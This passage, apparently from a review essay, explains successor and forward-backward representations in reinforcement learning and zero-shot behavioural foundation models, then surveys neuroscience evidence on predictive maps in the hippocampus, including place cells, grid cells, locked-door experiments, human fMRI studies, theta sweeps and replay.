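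Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, let the network learn the features too. Their forward–backward representation has two parts. $F(s,a,z)$ summarises where the agent goes from $s$ after taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi_z$, and $B(s',a')$ summarises how an agent gets to $s'$ and takes $a'$ there. Both are lists of $d$ numbers, and training fits them so that

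$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a')=F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')\,\rho(s',a'),\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

Here $M^{\pi_z}$ is the successor representation extended to state-action pairs, and $\rho(s',a')$ is the share of the training data in which the agent takes $a'$ in $s'$.

Someone who wants the agent to pursue a reward $r$ calculates

$$z_r=\sum_{s',a'}\rho(s',a')\,r(s',a')\,B(s',a').$$

As with the SR, multiplying expected visits by rewards gives the action value, here $Q=F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$. In each state, $\pi_{z_r}$ takes the action that maximises its own action value, which makes it optimal for $r$. The agent needs no search or further learning to find this policy.

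The representation covers only the policies $\pi_z$. If the factorisation is exact, these include every policy that always takes the same action in the same state, because each such policy is optimal for a reward of 1 when the agent takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise. They don't include policies that choose randomly between actions, such as the policy of the agent that goes left with probability 0.9.

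An exact factorisation is rarely feasible. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that it requires $d$ to be at least the number of state-action pairs. Our maze has 12 pairs, from six places and two actions, but a robot with continuous positions has infinitely many. With a smaller $d$, the representation treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero, and the paper shows that the error in the predicted values can then be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

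Touati and Ollivier found that the losses are mostly local. In a grid of four rooms with $d=25$, the agent often stopped right next to its goal, and the values were visibly less blurred at $d=75$. With about 100 dimensions, the method could navigate in the video game *Ms. Pacman* from screen images, where its best version matched a specialised goal-reaching method on 148 target positions. In several environments, including *Ms. Pacman*, the agent could also avoid forbidden places specified only after training, or go to the nearer of two targets.

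The formula depends on coverage through $\rho$. If the always-left agent collects the data, $\rho$ is zero at E, so a reward there adds nothing to $z_r$ and the agent ignores it. The designer could instead set $z=B(E)$, but would then rely on a network that was not trained on E. Touati and Ollivier state that their method does not solve exploration. They collected data with random actions in the mazes, and elsewhere mostly by following the policies $\pi_z$ for random $z$. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) instead collects experience that should reduce the uncertainty in the predicted visits.

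### What recent models achieve

Researchers now call these agents behavioural foundation models. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines one as an agent that trains on experience without rewards and can then immediately produce a nearly optimal policy for any of a broad range of rewards. Two examples control humanoid bodies. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) adds the agent's own runs of its learned policies to the training data, which should bring the data closer to the policies the agent has to predict. Its method also keeps the policies close to recordings of human movement. *BFM-Zero* (2025) builds on this method, and users can ask the model to track a motion or maximise a reward.

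Zheng and colleagues reimplemented seven methods, including forward–backward representations (FB) and one-step FB, their own simplified version, and tested them on new tasks without further training. The table gives average scores for six of their ten domains. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
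| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Robot arm | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Ant robot in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Moving a single cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |

No method did best in all ten domains, and one-step FB was best or close to it in five. These scores, like the Horde tests of the eight learned policies, measure how well the agents act, not whether they correctly predict where their policies lead.

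Zheng and colleagues tested that separately in a world with three states and three actions, small enough to calculate every correct answer. They trained FB on the exact expected visits, so gaps in the data cannot explain its errors. After 100,000 training steps, the error in its predicted visits (relative to the data distribution) had levelled off at about 0.04. Action values should also follow any rescaling or constant shift of the rewards, so that doubling every reward doubles every action value. FB's values did not do this exactly. These errors are modest, but they occurred in about the easiest world one could choose.

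Zheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a circular dependency. $F$ determines which action each policy takes, and the policies determine what $F$ should predict, so the correct prediction changes as the network learns. They prove that the usual convergence argument does not apply, which leaves open whether FB converges.

One-step FB removes the circularity by predicting future visits only under the policy that collected the data. In the three-state world, all its errors fell to $10^{-7}$ or less within 40,000 steps. For a new reward, it chooses the action with the highest value under that one policy. Given data from our random agent, an accurate one-step FB would value turning right at S at 0.162 and turning left at 0.81, so it would go left, although going right twice is worth 1.62. Its values would be correct for taking one action and then following the random policy. Zheng and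 colleagues acknowledge that the method can fall short when the best policy requires several rounds of improvement. The agent's predictions are more accurate partly because they cover only one policy. Since the two versions predict different things, their errors are not directly comparable.

### Policies far from the data

To make predictions about a new policy, the network has to join steps from different runs, so it has to rely on TD learning. TD learning passes errors about actions missing from the data back to earlier states. If the recorded runs already follow the target policy, they don't need to be joined, and the network can learn directly from the states that came later in each run, as *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) notes.

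This affects behaviour as well as predictions. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that biased value estimates can reduce the agent to imitating its data instead of finding better actions. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) avoids the problem when learning its features by training the network to predict its own internal summary of the next state, a prediction that doesn't depend on any policy. With an extra term to stop the summaries from all becoming alike, the features did about as well as those from more complex methods. The agent still has to learn successor features from these features, and the successor features depend on the policy.

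Geometric horizon models, which generate examples of future states instead of counting visits, give the most direct comparison of predictions with outcomes. If an agent follows a policy and stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, the model generates a state where the agent might be when it stops. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes how a model can learn this from another policy's data. With probability $1-\gamma$, the training target is the observed next state. Otherwise, it is a state that the model generates from that next state, assuming that the policy being predicted chooses the next action.

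*Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) tested such models on policies that the researchers had trained separately, one for each task. They compared the models' samples from 64 starting states with states from real runs of the policies, and measured the error in the resulting values. In a simple navigation task with $\gamma=0.99$, or looking about 100 steps ahead, the best versions had errors nearly 10,000 times smaller than those of naive versions of the same methods. Accuracy claims need this kind of check against recorded runs of the target policy. The comparison varied how far ahead the models had to predict, but it did not vary how far the policies departed from the data. Measuring the effect of that departure would require grouping the target policies by how much of their route the data cover and comparing the errors between groups.

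## The hippocampus as a predictive map, and tests in people

The designers of the agents in the previous section chose which policies their agents would make predictions about. In rats and people, neuroscientists have to infer from brain activity and behaviour whether such predictions exist and which policy they concern. Most of this work is about the hippocampus, a part of the brain that supports memory and navigation. An influential theory holds that cells there carry a successor representation. If so, they carry expectations about the policy the animal is following, and evidence of predictions about other policies has to come mainly from behaviour.

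### Place cells and grid cells

In the 1970s, John O'Keefe and his colleagues found cells in the rat hippocampus, called place cells, that each fire mainly when the rat is in a particular area, the cell's place field. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* (2024) recounts O'Keefe's suggestion that one could work out a rat's location fairly easily from the activity of these cells. On this view, the hippocampus holds a map of space, and the active cells mark the animal's current position on it.

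The map is local. When a rat enters a new environment, its place cells take on new firing fields, which is called remapping. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* (2026) therefore describes place cells as producing many separate maps, none of which gives the distance between places in different environments.

Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, each fire at many places, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the whole floor. These places are close together for some grid cells and far apart for others. Researchers first thought that grid cells let the animal keep track of how far it had moved.

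### One cell as a column, all cells as a row

Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, propose that place cells encode where the animal is going to be. In their model, each cell stands for one place $s'$. When the animal is at $s$, the cell fires at a rate proportional to $M_\pi(s,s')$, the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ under the animal's current policy. The firing rates of all the cells at one moment then form a row of the SR, and the place field of a single cell, mapped by recording the cell as the animal moves around, is a column.

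Suppose the always-left agent had one such cell for each of the six places in our maze. When the agent is at S, the cells for S, A and C fire at rates of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the other three are silent. The cell for C fires at 0.81 when the agent is at S, at 0.9 when it is at A and at 1 when it is at C. The cell's firing field therefore stretches back along the route towards the start, although the cells active at any moment represent the agent's current place and the places ahead of it.

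The cell for E fires only when the agent is at E. So even if the theory is entirely correct, an experimenter who records these cells while the agent is at S would learn nothing about the policy of always going right. If the experimenter put the agent at B, the cells for B and D would fire. Their firing would reflect an expectation about a place the agent never visits, but still under the policy of going left.

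When an animal explores an open box at random, the theory is hard to tell apart from a plain map of space. The animal will probably be near its present position soon and may be further away later, so every predicted field is a round patch that fades with distance. Stachenfeld and colleagues therefore looked at situations where the predictions differ, and compared the SR with two alternatives. In these, a cell's firing depends either on the straight-line distance to the centre of its field or on the average length of a path to the centre that goes round obstacles.

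### Fields that stretch, bend and crowd together

The clearest difference comes from narrow tracks that a rat runs repeatedly in one direction. Mehta and colleagues (2000) found that place fields in CA1, a region of the hippocampus, became increasingly skewed against the direction of travel. The cell for C in the maze has a field of this shape because the agent can predict C before it gets there. Neither alternative produces the skew, because both ignore the direction of travel.

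The skew is evidence for a map that depends on behaviour, but only on behaviour the rat has repeated many times. The skew may also be limited to part of the hippocampus. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki, 2026) cites recordings in which it was prominent in CA1 but largely absent from CA3, the region that feeds into CA1.

Barriers provide weaker evidence. The SR predicts that place fields stop at a wall, because an animal takes a while to get from one side to the other, and they usually do. But a map based on path lengths predicts the same. Alvernhe and colleagues put a barrier into a maze so that rats had to take a detour, and the fields near the barrier changed significantly more than those further away. Stachenfeld and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simulation, where the discount factor keeps the effect local. The boundary vector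 cell model could also explain the change, without any prediction by the animal. In this model, place cells receive their input from neurons that respond to nearby walls, so adding a barrier changes their firing.

Rewards affect place fields too. In an experiment by Hollup and colleagues, rats swam round a ring-shaped pool to find a hidden platform. The segment with the platform contained the most place field centres, followed by the segment just before it. In the SR simulation, the animal lingers near the platform and swims in one direction, which raises firing around the platform and stretches fields backwards from it. But the simulated fields also grow larger near the platform, while the real ones were about the same size everywhere. Stachenfeld and colleagues accept that their account of reward is incomplete.

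Their theory also predicts when place fields should shift. The SR doesn't contain rewards, so a new reward should leave the fields unchanged at first. The fields should shift only as the animal changes its route and repeats the new one.

Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki raise the related objection that existing models of the predictive map start from evenly spaced place fields, whereas real ones crowd around rewards and objects. The first stage of their own model builds place-like cells from entorhinal signals, including reward and object signals, and the second learns successor features from these cells. The model reproduces the crowding around objects in a square arena and around a reward on a track, as well as the backward skew. This answers the objection, but if reward signals from outside the hippocampus can cause the crowding, crowded fields near a platform are no longer much evidence that the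 cells predict anything.

The theory also implies that changing the policy alone should change the map. Carvalho and colleagues cite Markus and colleagues (1995), who trained rats to switch between foraging freely and running directed routes, and found that the switch could markedly alter place-cell firing. A rat may keep a separate map for each task. Geerts and colleagues (2024) propose such a model, in which an animal learns one predictive map per context and infers which context it is in, rather like Madarasz's agent with several maps. Such a rat would still hold expectations about its directed routes while it forages, but a recording of the map in use would not reveal them.

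### Grid patterns as eigenvectors

Stachenfeld and colleagues extend the theory to grid cells. They propose that grid cells hold a compressed version of the predictive map, made from its eigenvectors. An eigenvector of $M$ is a pattern of numbers over places that $M$ stretches or shrinks without changing its shape. If $v$ is such a pattern for the table of single steps, so that $Pv=\mu v$, the series for $M$ gives

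$$Mv=(1+\gamma\mu+\gamma^2\mu^2+\dots)\,v=\frac{1}{1-\gamma\mu}\,v.$$

The patterns are therefore the same for every discount factor, and only their weights differ. For an animal that wanders at random in an open box, the patterns are waves across the floor. A broad wave has a $\mu$ close to 1, because its value hardly changes from one place to the next. With $\gamma=0.9$, a broad wave with $\mu=0.99$ has a weight of 9.2 and a fine one with $\mu=0.5$ has a weight of 1.8. With $\gamma=0.99$, the weights are 50 and 2.0, so a map with a long horizon consists mostly of broad waves.

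An animal could use this to clean up a map it is still learning, by keeping the broad patterns and dropping the fine ones, where much of the noise is. Stachenfeld and colleagues showed in simulations that this gives a more accurate map of an environment with several compartments, without blurring it across walls. The same patterns also mark doorways and other bottlenecks, which make good intermediate goals for a planner.

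Grid cells respond to the shape of a room as the SR predicts. Krupic and colleagues found that grids line up with the walls in square rooms and vary more in orientation in round ones. In a trapezoid, the grid on one side differs from the grid on the other. The eigenvectors of the SR show all these effects.

They also differ from real grids. They generally lack the hexagonal pattern, and in a rectangular room their spacing can differ between the two directions, whereas a real grid's is about the same in all directions. Stachenfeld and colleagues reply that a further constraint removes much of the difference. Dordek and colleagues had compressed simulated place fields in a similar way and found that the patterns became more hexagonal when all values had to be zero or above, as firing rates are.

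But Dordek and colleagues compressed ordinary round place fields, which contain no prediction, so grid-like patterns can also come from a plain map of space. Carvalho and colleagues add that the eigenvectors of the SR depend relatively little on the policy. Even if grid cells do hold these eigenvectors, an experimenter could learn little from them about what a rat expects of one policy rather than another.

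### Rats that knew about the locked doors

If place cells encode expected visits, closing a passage should change their firing even when everything looks the same. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, tested this with four identical boxes arranged in a square. Rats moved between the boxes by pushing through saloon-type doors, which the experimenters could lock in one or both directions. A bell on one of the boxes signalled food inside. The rat went there to forage, and the next bell rang once it had finished.

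Five rats each went through several sequences of five sessions. All doors were open in the first two sessions. In the next two, either one door was locked in both directions or all doors were locked in one direction. In the last session, all doors were open again.

The rats learned the changes quickly. Within the first quarter of a session, they were pushing less on locked doors than on open ones. Duvelle and colleagues recorded 261 place cells in the sequences with one closed door and 161 in the others. But the cells' firing maps changed no more between an open and a locked session than between two open sessions, even within 25 centimetres of the doors. In the sequences with one closed door, 13 cells changed in a way that could reflect the locked door, no more than had changed between the two open sessions.

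This result weakens the evidence from barriers. A barrier changes both the available routes and the layout of the walls, while a locked door changes only the routes. Since locking a door had no visible effect on place cells, the effect of a barrier may well come from the change in layout.

It is less clear how much the result counts against the SR. Duvelle and colleagues mainly analysed periods when the rats were foraging inside a box, because locked doors change how rats travel between boxes, and place cells respond to speed and direction of movement. But the SR depends on the policy. If a rat uses a separate map while it forages, and its foraging policy keeps it inside the box, locking the door removes few expected visits and the map should hardly change. If it uses one map for the whole session, the fields near the door should have shown a change that the study did not find.

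The rats knew something that the firing rates of these cells did not reflect. That knowledge could be in the joint activity of many cells. *A Topological Model of the Hippocampal Cell Assembly Network* (2016) cites simulations in which a population of place cells encodes how a whole environment is connected, although no single cell does. It could also be outside the hippocampus, in a world model that the rat consults when it needs a route.

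The rats' behaviour is evidence of what they expected from actions they did not take. A rat that leaves a locked door alone appears to expect that pushing would not get it through. This expectation was correct during the locked sessions, but the rats still pushed less on those doors in the last session, when all the doors opened again. Their expectation about a one-time deviation was outdated, and by avoiding those doors they missed the experience that would have corrected it.

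### Predicting a sequence of dots

Researchers can't usually record single cells in healthy people, so they use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of many neurons. Garvert and colleagues (2017) showed people objects in an order that seemed random but came from a hidden network, in which each object could be followed only by certain others. Activity in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex reflected these relationships. In another experiment, which Stachenfeld and colleagues simulated, people moved around a virtual city with teleporters. Two objects evoked more similar activity patterns in the hippocampus if they were close together in space or if the journey between them was short.

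This kind of similarity fits the SR, but it might also come from a simple association between things that occur close together. An association works in both directions, whereas a prediction only runs forwards. Ekman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) tested for this difference in *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex*. They showed 35 people four dots, A, B, C and D, in rapid succession and always in the same order. After 512 repetitions, they sometimes showed only one dot. If the brain predicts what comes next, seeing B alone should raise activity for the locations of C and D but not A.

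They found this in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, where each location in view has its own patch of neurons. Activity was higher at the locations of later dots than at those of earlier ones ($t(34)=6.45$, $p<0.001$). The SR fitted the data better than a model in which all four dots bring each other to mind, though not by a wide margin ($p=0.028$). The average fitted discount factor was 0.14, so each further dot counted about a seventh as much as the one before, and the predictions barely reached past the next dot.

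The hippocampus has no such orderly layout, so Ekman and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the eight possible dot locations from its activity. Across the group, the classifier's accuracy was low, at 15 per cent, but reliably above the 12.5 per cent expected by chance. When people saw a single dot from the sequence, the classifier found more evidence for the later locations than for the earlier ones ($p=0.009$).

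Two details fit the SR less well. Activity in V1 at the locations of earlier dots fell below baseline, whereas the SR predicts only that it should not rise. When the researchers showed single dots after the main task, the pattern in the hippocampus faded with distance in the sequence both forwards and backwards. A model based on distance in time fitted this pattern better than the SR did ($p=0.003$).

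Ekman and colleagues also acknowledge that their design can't strictly distinguish a stored SR from a world model that computes the next dots when one appears. They favour the stored SR because people had no decision to make when a single dot appeared. The study concerns only a practised sequence. Participants never chose which dot would come next, so there was no alternative policy for them to have expectations about.

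Other parts of the brain may predict further ahead. Mehrotra and Dubé (2023), in *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus*, review an fMRI study of people navigating a virtual environment. The distance over which activity predicted the future varied along the length of the hippocampus and was always longer in the prefrontal cortex. This would fit a set of maps with different discount factors.

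### Changed rewards, changed paths and changed choices

Behaviour can distinguish a stored SR from a world model because the two respond differently to changes that a person learns about only at a later stage of a path. According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024), researchers had traditionally treated any successful adjustment to such changes as a sign of a world model. Momennejad and colleagues (2017) designed an experiment to test whether some of this adjustment comes from an SR.

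In a design described by Carvalho and colleagues, people first learned two sequences. State 1 led to state 3 and then to state 5, which paid \$10. State 2 led to state 4 and then to state 6, which paid \$1. In a second phase, people started from states 3 and 4. In one condition, they found that the rewards of states 5 and 6 had swapped. In the other, the rewards were the same, but state 3 now led to state 6 and state 4 to state 5. Finally, people chose between states 1 and 2, which they had not seen since the change. State 2 was now the better choice in both conditions.

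As in the maze, someone with a stored SR should choose correctly after the rewards change but not after the transitions change. Someone relying on cached values should choose incorrectly in both cases, and someone using a world model should choose correctly in both.

People adjusted in both conditions, but significantly better when the rewards had changed than when the transitions had. A world model could also produce this result if people learn new rewards faster than new transitions. Momennejad and colleagues therefore ran another version in which people chose their own path, and a reward then appeared in a state that a good policy had previously avoided. This is the same test as raising the reward at E for the always-left agent, whose map has no entry for E at S.

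| What changed | Cached values | Stored SR | World model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rewards at the end | Fail | Adapts | Adapts | Adjusted best |
| The transitions to the end | Fail | Fails | Adapts | Adjusted less well |
| The reward in a state that people used to avoid | Fail | Fails | Adapts | Adjusted less well |

Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a successor representation (SR) with a world model. People had extra difficulty adjusting to a newly rewarding state, which suggests that they had stored a map of the policy they had practised. When they did adjust, they must have had some way to predict the results of a policy they hadn't been following.

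People may not need a world model for some of their adjustment to changed transitions. In the model by Geerts and colleagues, an animal or person also tracks how uncertain its predictions are and how they vary together. Because state 1 leads to state 3, the predictions for the two states are linked. When someone learns that state 3 now leads to state 6, their prediction for state 1 also shifts, even though they haven't returned to state 1. This would explain why people adjust partly, but not fully, to changed transitions.

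An SR can also help or hinder depending on what the brain uses it for. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* (2025) simulates agents with two parts, a critic that estimates values and an actor that chooses actions. The agents learned to reach a reward, which then swapped places with a punishment. They lost the least time after the swap when only the critic used the SR. When only the actor used it, 148 of 500 runs ended before the agent reached the reward's new location 20 times, compared with none when only the critic used it. A person who does badly after such a change may therefore have the same map as someone who does well, but use it differently.

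De Cothi and colleagues (2022) compared people and rats in a more natural setting. Both had to find a hidden goal in a 10-by-10 grid, a real maze for the rats and a virtual one for the people. After a training phase with every square open, the experimenters blocked different squares in each of 25 layouts and gave ten trials on each. Carvalho and colleagues report that the choices of both species were most like those of an SR agent. A world-model agent came second and an agent with cached values last. Mazes that were hard for the SR agent also tended to be hard for people and rats. This suggests that both species carried over expectations from earlier layouts and updated them as they moved. The comparison covered only three types of algorithm, so another might fit better.

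*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and most recent of these experiments, which tested 520 people online, half of them with high-risk drinking habits. In each condition, participants learned the best of four paths through an environment with ten states. They then made nine trips that started partway through and revealed a change. Back at the start, they chose a path five times without seeing the results. The experiment used the three kinds of change in the table and a fourth, in which a reward appeared in an empty state on a path people had sometimes taken. The setting was a virtual bar with drinks as rewards for half the participants, and an apartment with hidden cash for the others.

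Neither cached values, nor a standard world model, nor a mixture of the two could explain the choices. Musial and colleagues think people probably used something like an SR for a random policy, possibly a simplified SR that lists only rewarded states. High-risk drinkers did not use it more than others, though the researchers had expected them to. Both groups appeared to use it less in the bar, where their choices looked more like those of an agent with cached values.

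A random-policy map would be relevant to our question because it describes a policy that the participants were not following. They had settled on the best path, but the map would cover every path, so people with such a map would have expectations about paths they avoid. Those expectations would assume random choices later on. In our maze, when the reward at E rises to 10, this map gives turning right at S a value of $0.81\times5=4.05$. An agent using it would therefore turn right, while an agent using the always-left map would not. The value is still too low, since going right twice yields 8.1.

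There are two reasons for caution. First, Musial and colleagues could not exclude a world model that learns rewards faster than transitions, the explanation that Momennejad and colleagues believed they had ruled out. Second, their simulations showed that an ordinary SR produces the expected pattern in this task only if it discounts the future heavily. With weak discounting, it failed after every kind of change, so a person with a far-sighted SR would be hard to distinguish from someone without an SR.

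### Strategies kept from earlier tasks

People may also keep several old strategies and compare them when given a new task, as in generalised policy improvement. Tomov and colleagues (2021) tested this with tasks in which the paths stayed the same but the value of what lay along them changed. Carvalho and colleagues illustrate the design with a person who learns where to go when hungry and where to go when groggy, and then, on a single test trial, is hungry, groggy and looking for fun.

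Suppose one path leads to 10 units of food and 5 of fun, a second to 10 units of coffee, and a third to 6 units each of food, fun and coffee. A person learns to take the first path when hungry and the second when groggy. When all three things count equally, the paths are worth 15, 10 and 18. Someone who compares the two learned strategies will choose the first path, while someone who plans with a complete world model will choose the third.

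Tomov and colleagues found that people tended to reuse whichever old strategy did better on the new task, even when another path was better than both. Neither cached values nor full planning could explain this. In the illustration, people also could not succeed by picking the old task most similar to the new one, because the new task is equally similar to both. They have to know how much fun each old path offers, even though fun was worth nothing when they learned those paths.

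This is the best evidence here that people evaluate policies other than the one they end up following, since preferring the better strategy requires some estimate of the one they reject. We can't tell from the choices how people arrive at that estimate. People could look up stored features, or use a world model to run through just the two paths they remember. In both cases, they had already practised the strategies they compared. They tended to miss the best path when training had not taught them to take it.

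## Paths not taken in the rat hippocampus

Participants' choices in Tomov and colleagues' study suggest that people evaluate strategies they end up rejecting. But choices can't show when a person considers an alternative, or how far ahead they look. In rats, researchers can record many place cells at once and work out, several times a second, which place their firing corresponds to. Often it isn't the rat's current location, and sometimes it lies on a path that the rat then doesn't take.

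### Decoding a place from spikes

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. To decode a rat's position, researchers first let it run around the maze and measure each cell's average firing rate at every place. They then count the spikes in a short window of time and calculate how probable each place is given those counts. If $f_i(x)$ is the average rate of cell $i$ at place $x$, $n_i$ is the number of spikes it fired and $\tau$ is the length of the window, Bayes' rule gives

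$$P(x\mid n)\;\propto\;P(x)\prod_i f_i(x)^{n_i}\,e^{-\tau f_i(x)},$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of each place before we count any spikes. The formula assumes that each cell fires at random around its average rate, independently of the other cells. It also assumes that a cell's firing stands for the same place when the rat sits still as when it runs.

Suppose a rat stands at S in our maze and we record three cells, one each for S, A and B. Each fires 10 times a second at its own place and once a second at the other two. In one tenth-of-a-second window, the cell for B fires twice and the others are silent. If we treat the three places as equally likely beforehand, the probability of B is $100/102$, or 98 per cent, although the rat is at S. This could happen by chance, because a cell that fires once a second will fire at least twice in about one such window in 200, or roughly every 20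 seconds. Experimenters therefore record many cells and check whether the decoded paths occur more often than they would in shuffled data.

Johnson (2008), in *On the use of cognitive maps*, argues that treating every mismatch between a rat's decoded and actual position as an error leaves no room for memory or planning, which concern places where the animal isn't. But an experimenter who accepts mismatches can no longer check the decoder simply by comparing its output with the rat's actual position. Johnson proposes checking instead whether the cells are consistent with each other, since cells with fields in the same place should fire together even if the rat is elsewhere. Consistent firing makes noise an unlikely explanation for a mismatch, but it doesn't show whether the rat is remembering the place, planning to go there or doing neither.

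Many decoders also include a model of how position changes from one window to the next. This allows very short windows, but it might turn scattered spikes into a smooth path. *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan* (Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues, 2021) used such a decoder with 2-millisecond windows. Its median error was less than 5 centimetres while the rats were running. Repeating the analysis of pauses with a simpler decoder that had no movement model didn't change the main results.

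### Sweeps down both arms

While a rat moves, activity in its hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. In each cycle, the position decoded from this activity starts near or behind the rat and sweeps forward. This sweep is called a theta sequence. Johnson cites estimates that the sweeps move 10 to 15 times faster than the animal. According to Parra Barrero and Cheng (2023), they extend to the places where a rat running at its typical speed would have been a fixed time ago or would be a fixed time from now. On a track without junctions, these places are on the rat's usual route.

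At a junction, rats sometimes stop and look one way and then the other, which psychologists call vicarious trial and error. In *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded from the CA3 region of the hippocampus as rats made such decisions. In one task, six rats ran through four T-shaped junctions in a row, with food on only one side of the maze. They did 21 sessions with new mazes, starting at chance and improving within a few laps. In the other, a tone signalled which arm of a single T held food, and two rats learned this over 15 sessions. As the rats made a decision, the position decoded from the recorded cells swept first down one path and then down the other. The sweeps went ahead of the animal more than behind it, so they were not just random errors around its position.

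Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) found in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* that a rat's hippocampus can represent possible futures without the rat hesitating. They analysed 1,756 cells from 12 rats that ran up the central arm of a maze and then had to choose the left or right arm, alternating between trips. Some cells with fields in the left arm and others with fields in the right arm took turns firing, on alternate theta cycles. The cells for each possible future were therefore active for about an eighth of a second at a time, even when the rat was running fast. Cells were more likely to skip every other cycle when the rat was approaching the junction than when it was coming back.

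Kay and colleagues decoded position from all the cells together and found 141 periods in which the decoded arm changed on at least four successive cycles. This was more than in shuffled data ($p=0.0034$), and 93 of the periods were also unlikely to be chance when tested individually. They report a similar alternation between the rat's actual heading and the opposite one. That dataset as a whole also differed clearly from shuffled data, but only 767 of its 12,147 periods (about 6 per cent) passed the individual test at the 5 per cent level, which is hardly more than chance would produce.

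The decoded arm did not reliably predict which way the rat would turn, but other aspects of the firing did. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that about a third of the cells in CA1 fired quite differently on left and right trips, and that the researchers could predict the choice while the rat was still on the shared central arm. A rat's hippocampus can therefore carry information about the coming turn while the sweeps represent both arms.

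*Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (Vollan, Gardner and colleagues, 2025) reports that sweeps alternate between left and right in freely moving rats even when there is no junction. The sweeps also reached into places the rats had never visited and could not get to. In a maze with two arms ahead, an automatic scan of this kind would alternate between the arms whether or not the rat was comparing them. This makes it less certain that the rat is considering its two options in turn.

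Even if the rat does compare the two arms, it ordinarily visits both. In Kay and colleagues' task, the rat alternates between left and right from trip to trip. In the task with the tone, it goes left after one tone and right after the other. A sweep down the other arm might therefore be an expectation about a one-time deviation, or a memory of an earlier trip under the same policy. Neither recording gives evidence of a different policy, because the sweep covers only the path ahead and does not indicate what the rat would do later.

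### Replay of places far away

When a rat stops to eat or rest, theta gives way to short bursts of fast activity, at 150 to 250 cycles per second, called sharp-wave ripples. During these bursts, place cells often fire in the order in which the rat would pass through their fields, which is called replay. In one example from Johnson, a rat sat at a feeder while the decoded position ran through the whole maze in 220 milliseconds, a trip that takes the rat 10 to 12 seconds.

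Unlike the sweeps, replay can cover a whole route, including one the rat has never taken. Gillespie and colleagues cite recordings of replay along shortcuts that rats had never used and in places that they could see but not enter. Igata and colleagues (2021) found that an efficient route appeared in replay well before the rats began to use it reliably. Such replay is closer to an expectation about a different policy than anything in the theta recordings, because the whole route departs from current habits. However, new sequences can also arise without planning. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (Diekmann and Cheng, 2023) proposes a random process that selects experiences partly by their strength and similarity. This process could join pieces of different journeys without evaluating the result.

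Replay also takes obstacles into account. Widloski and Foster (2022) moved barriers around an arena between sessions and found that replayed paths went around the barriers in their new positions, although most place fields stayed where they were. The rats in Duvelle and colleagues' experiment may therefore have represented the locked doors in replay, since the order in which cells fire during replay can change with the available routes while each cell's firing map stays the same. Duvelle and colleagues' main analysis did not cover replay, so we don't know whether it changed when they locked a door.

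### What replay is for

One view is that replay helps the animal evaluate its options. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* describes experiments by Singer and colleagues in which rats chose between two paths. Once the rats chose correctly more than 85 per cent of the time, replay just before the choice was more likely to follow the correct path than the wrong one. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) gave rats a new goal in an open arena every day. Replay tended to run from wherever the rat was to that day's goal. Most combinations of start and goal were new, so the rats could not have been repeating one memorised journey.

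Gillespie and colleagues point out that in such experiments the rat's next destination is usually also a place where it has often found food. They designed a task to separate where the rat was going next from where it had often been fed. Four rats worked in a maze with eight arms, only one of which gave food at a time. On each trial, a rat had to hold its nose in a port near the centre for 2 to 20 seconds, which left time for replay before it chose an arm. After the rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards from the correct arm, the food moved to another arm without warning.

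The arm the rat was about to visit appeared in replay slightly more often than chance in some rats but not in others, and many trials contained no replay of it. We would expect it to appear often if replay helped to plan the rat's next move. Replay favoured the arm where the food had been before it was last relocated. While the rats were searching for the new goal, the old one made up about 20 per cent of the replay of distant places before a choice, compared with 12.5 per cent expected by chance. Rats also replayed arms more often when they had not visited them for five trials than when they had visited them in the last one or two.

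Replay didn't predict mistakes either. Rats replayed the correct arm no less often before errors than before correct choices. A statistical model that used the number of replays of the past, future, current-goal and previous-goal arms barely distinguished correct trials from errors. Rats were neither more nor less likely to visit the previous goal after replaying it, so the replay did not seem to serve as a warning. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay maintains memories of places that were important or that the rat has not visited recently.

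These results are strong evidence against the idea that each replay proposes the next move, but weaker evidence against planning in general, because the task requires little planning. Once a rat remembers which arm holds food, it only has to go there. Gillespie and colleagues also accept that other brain areas might treat some replays differently, although they know of no evidence for this.

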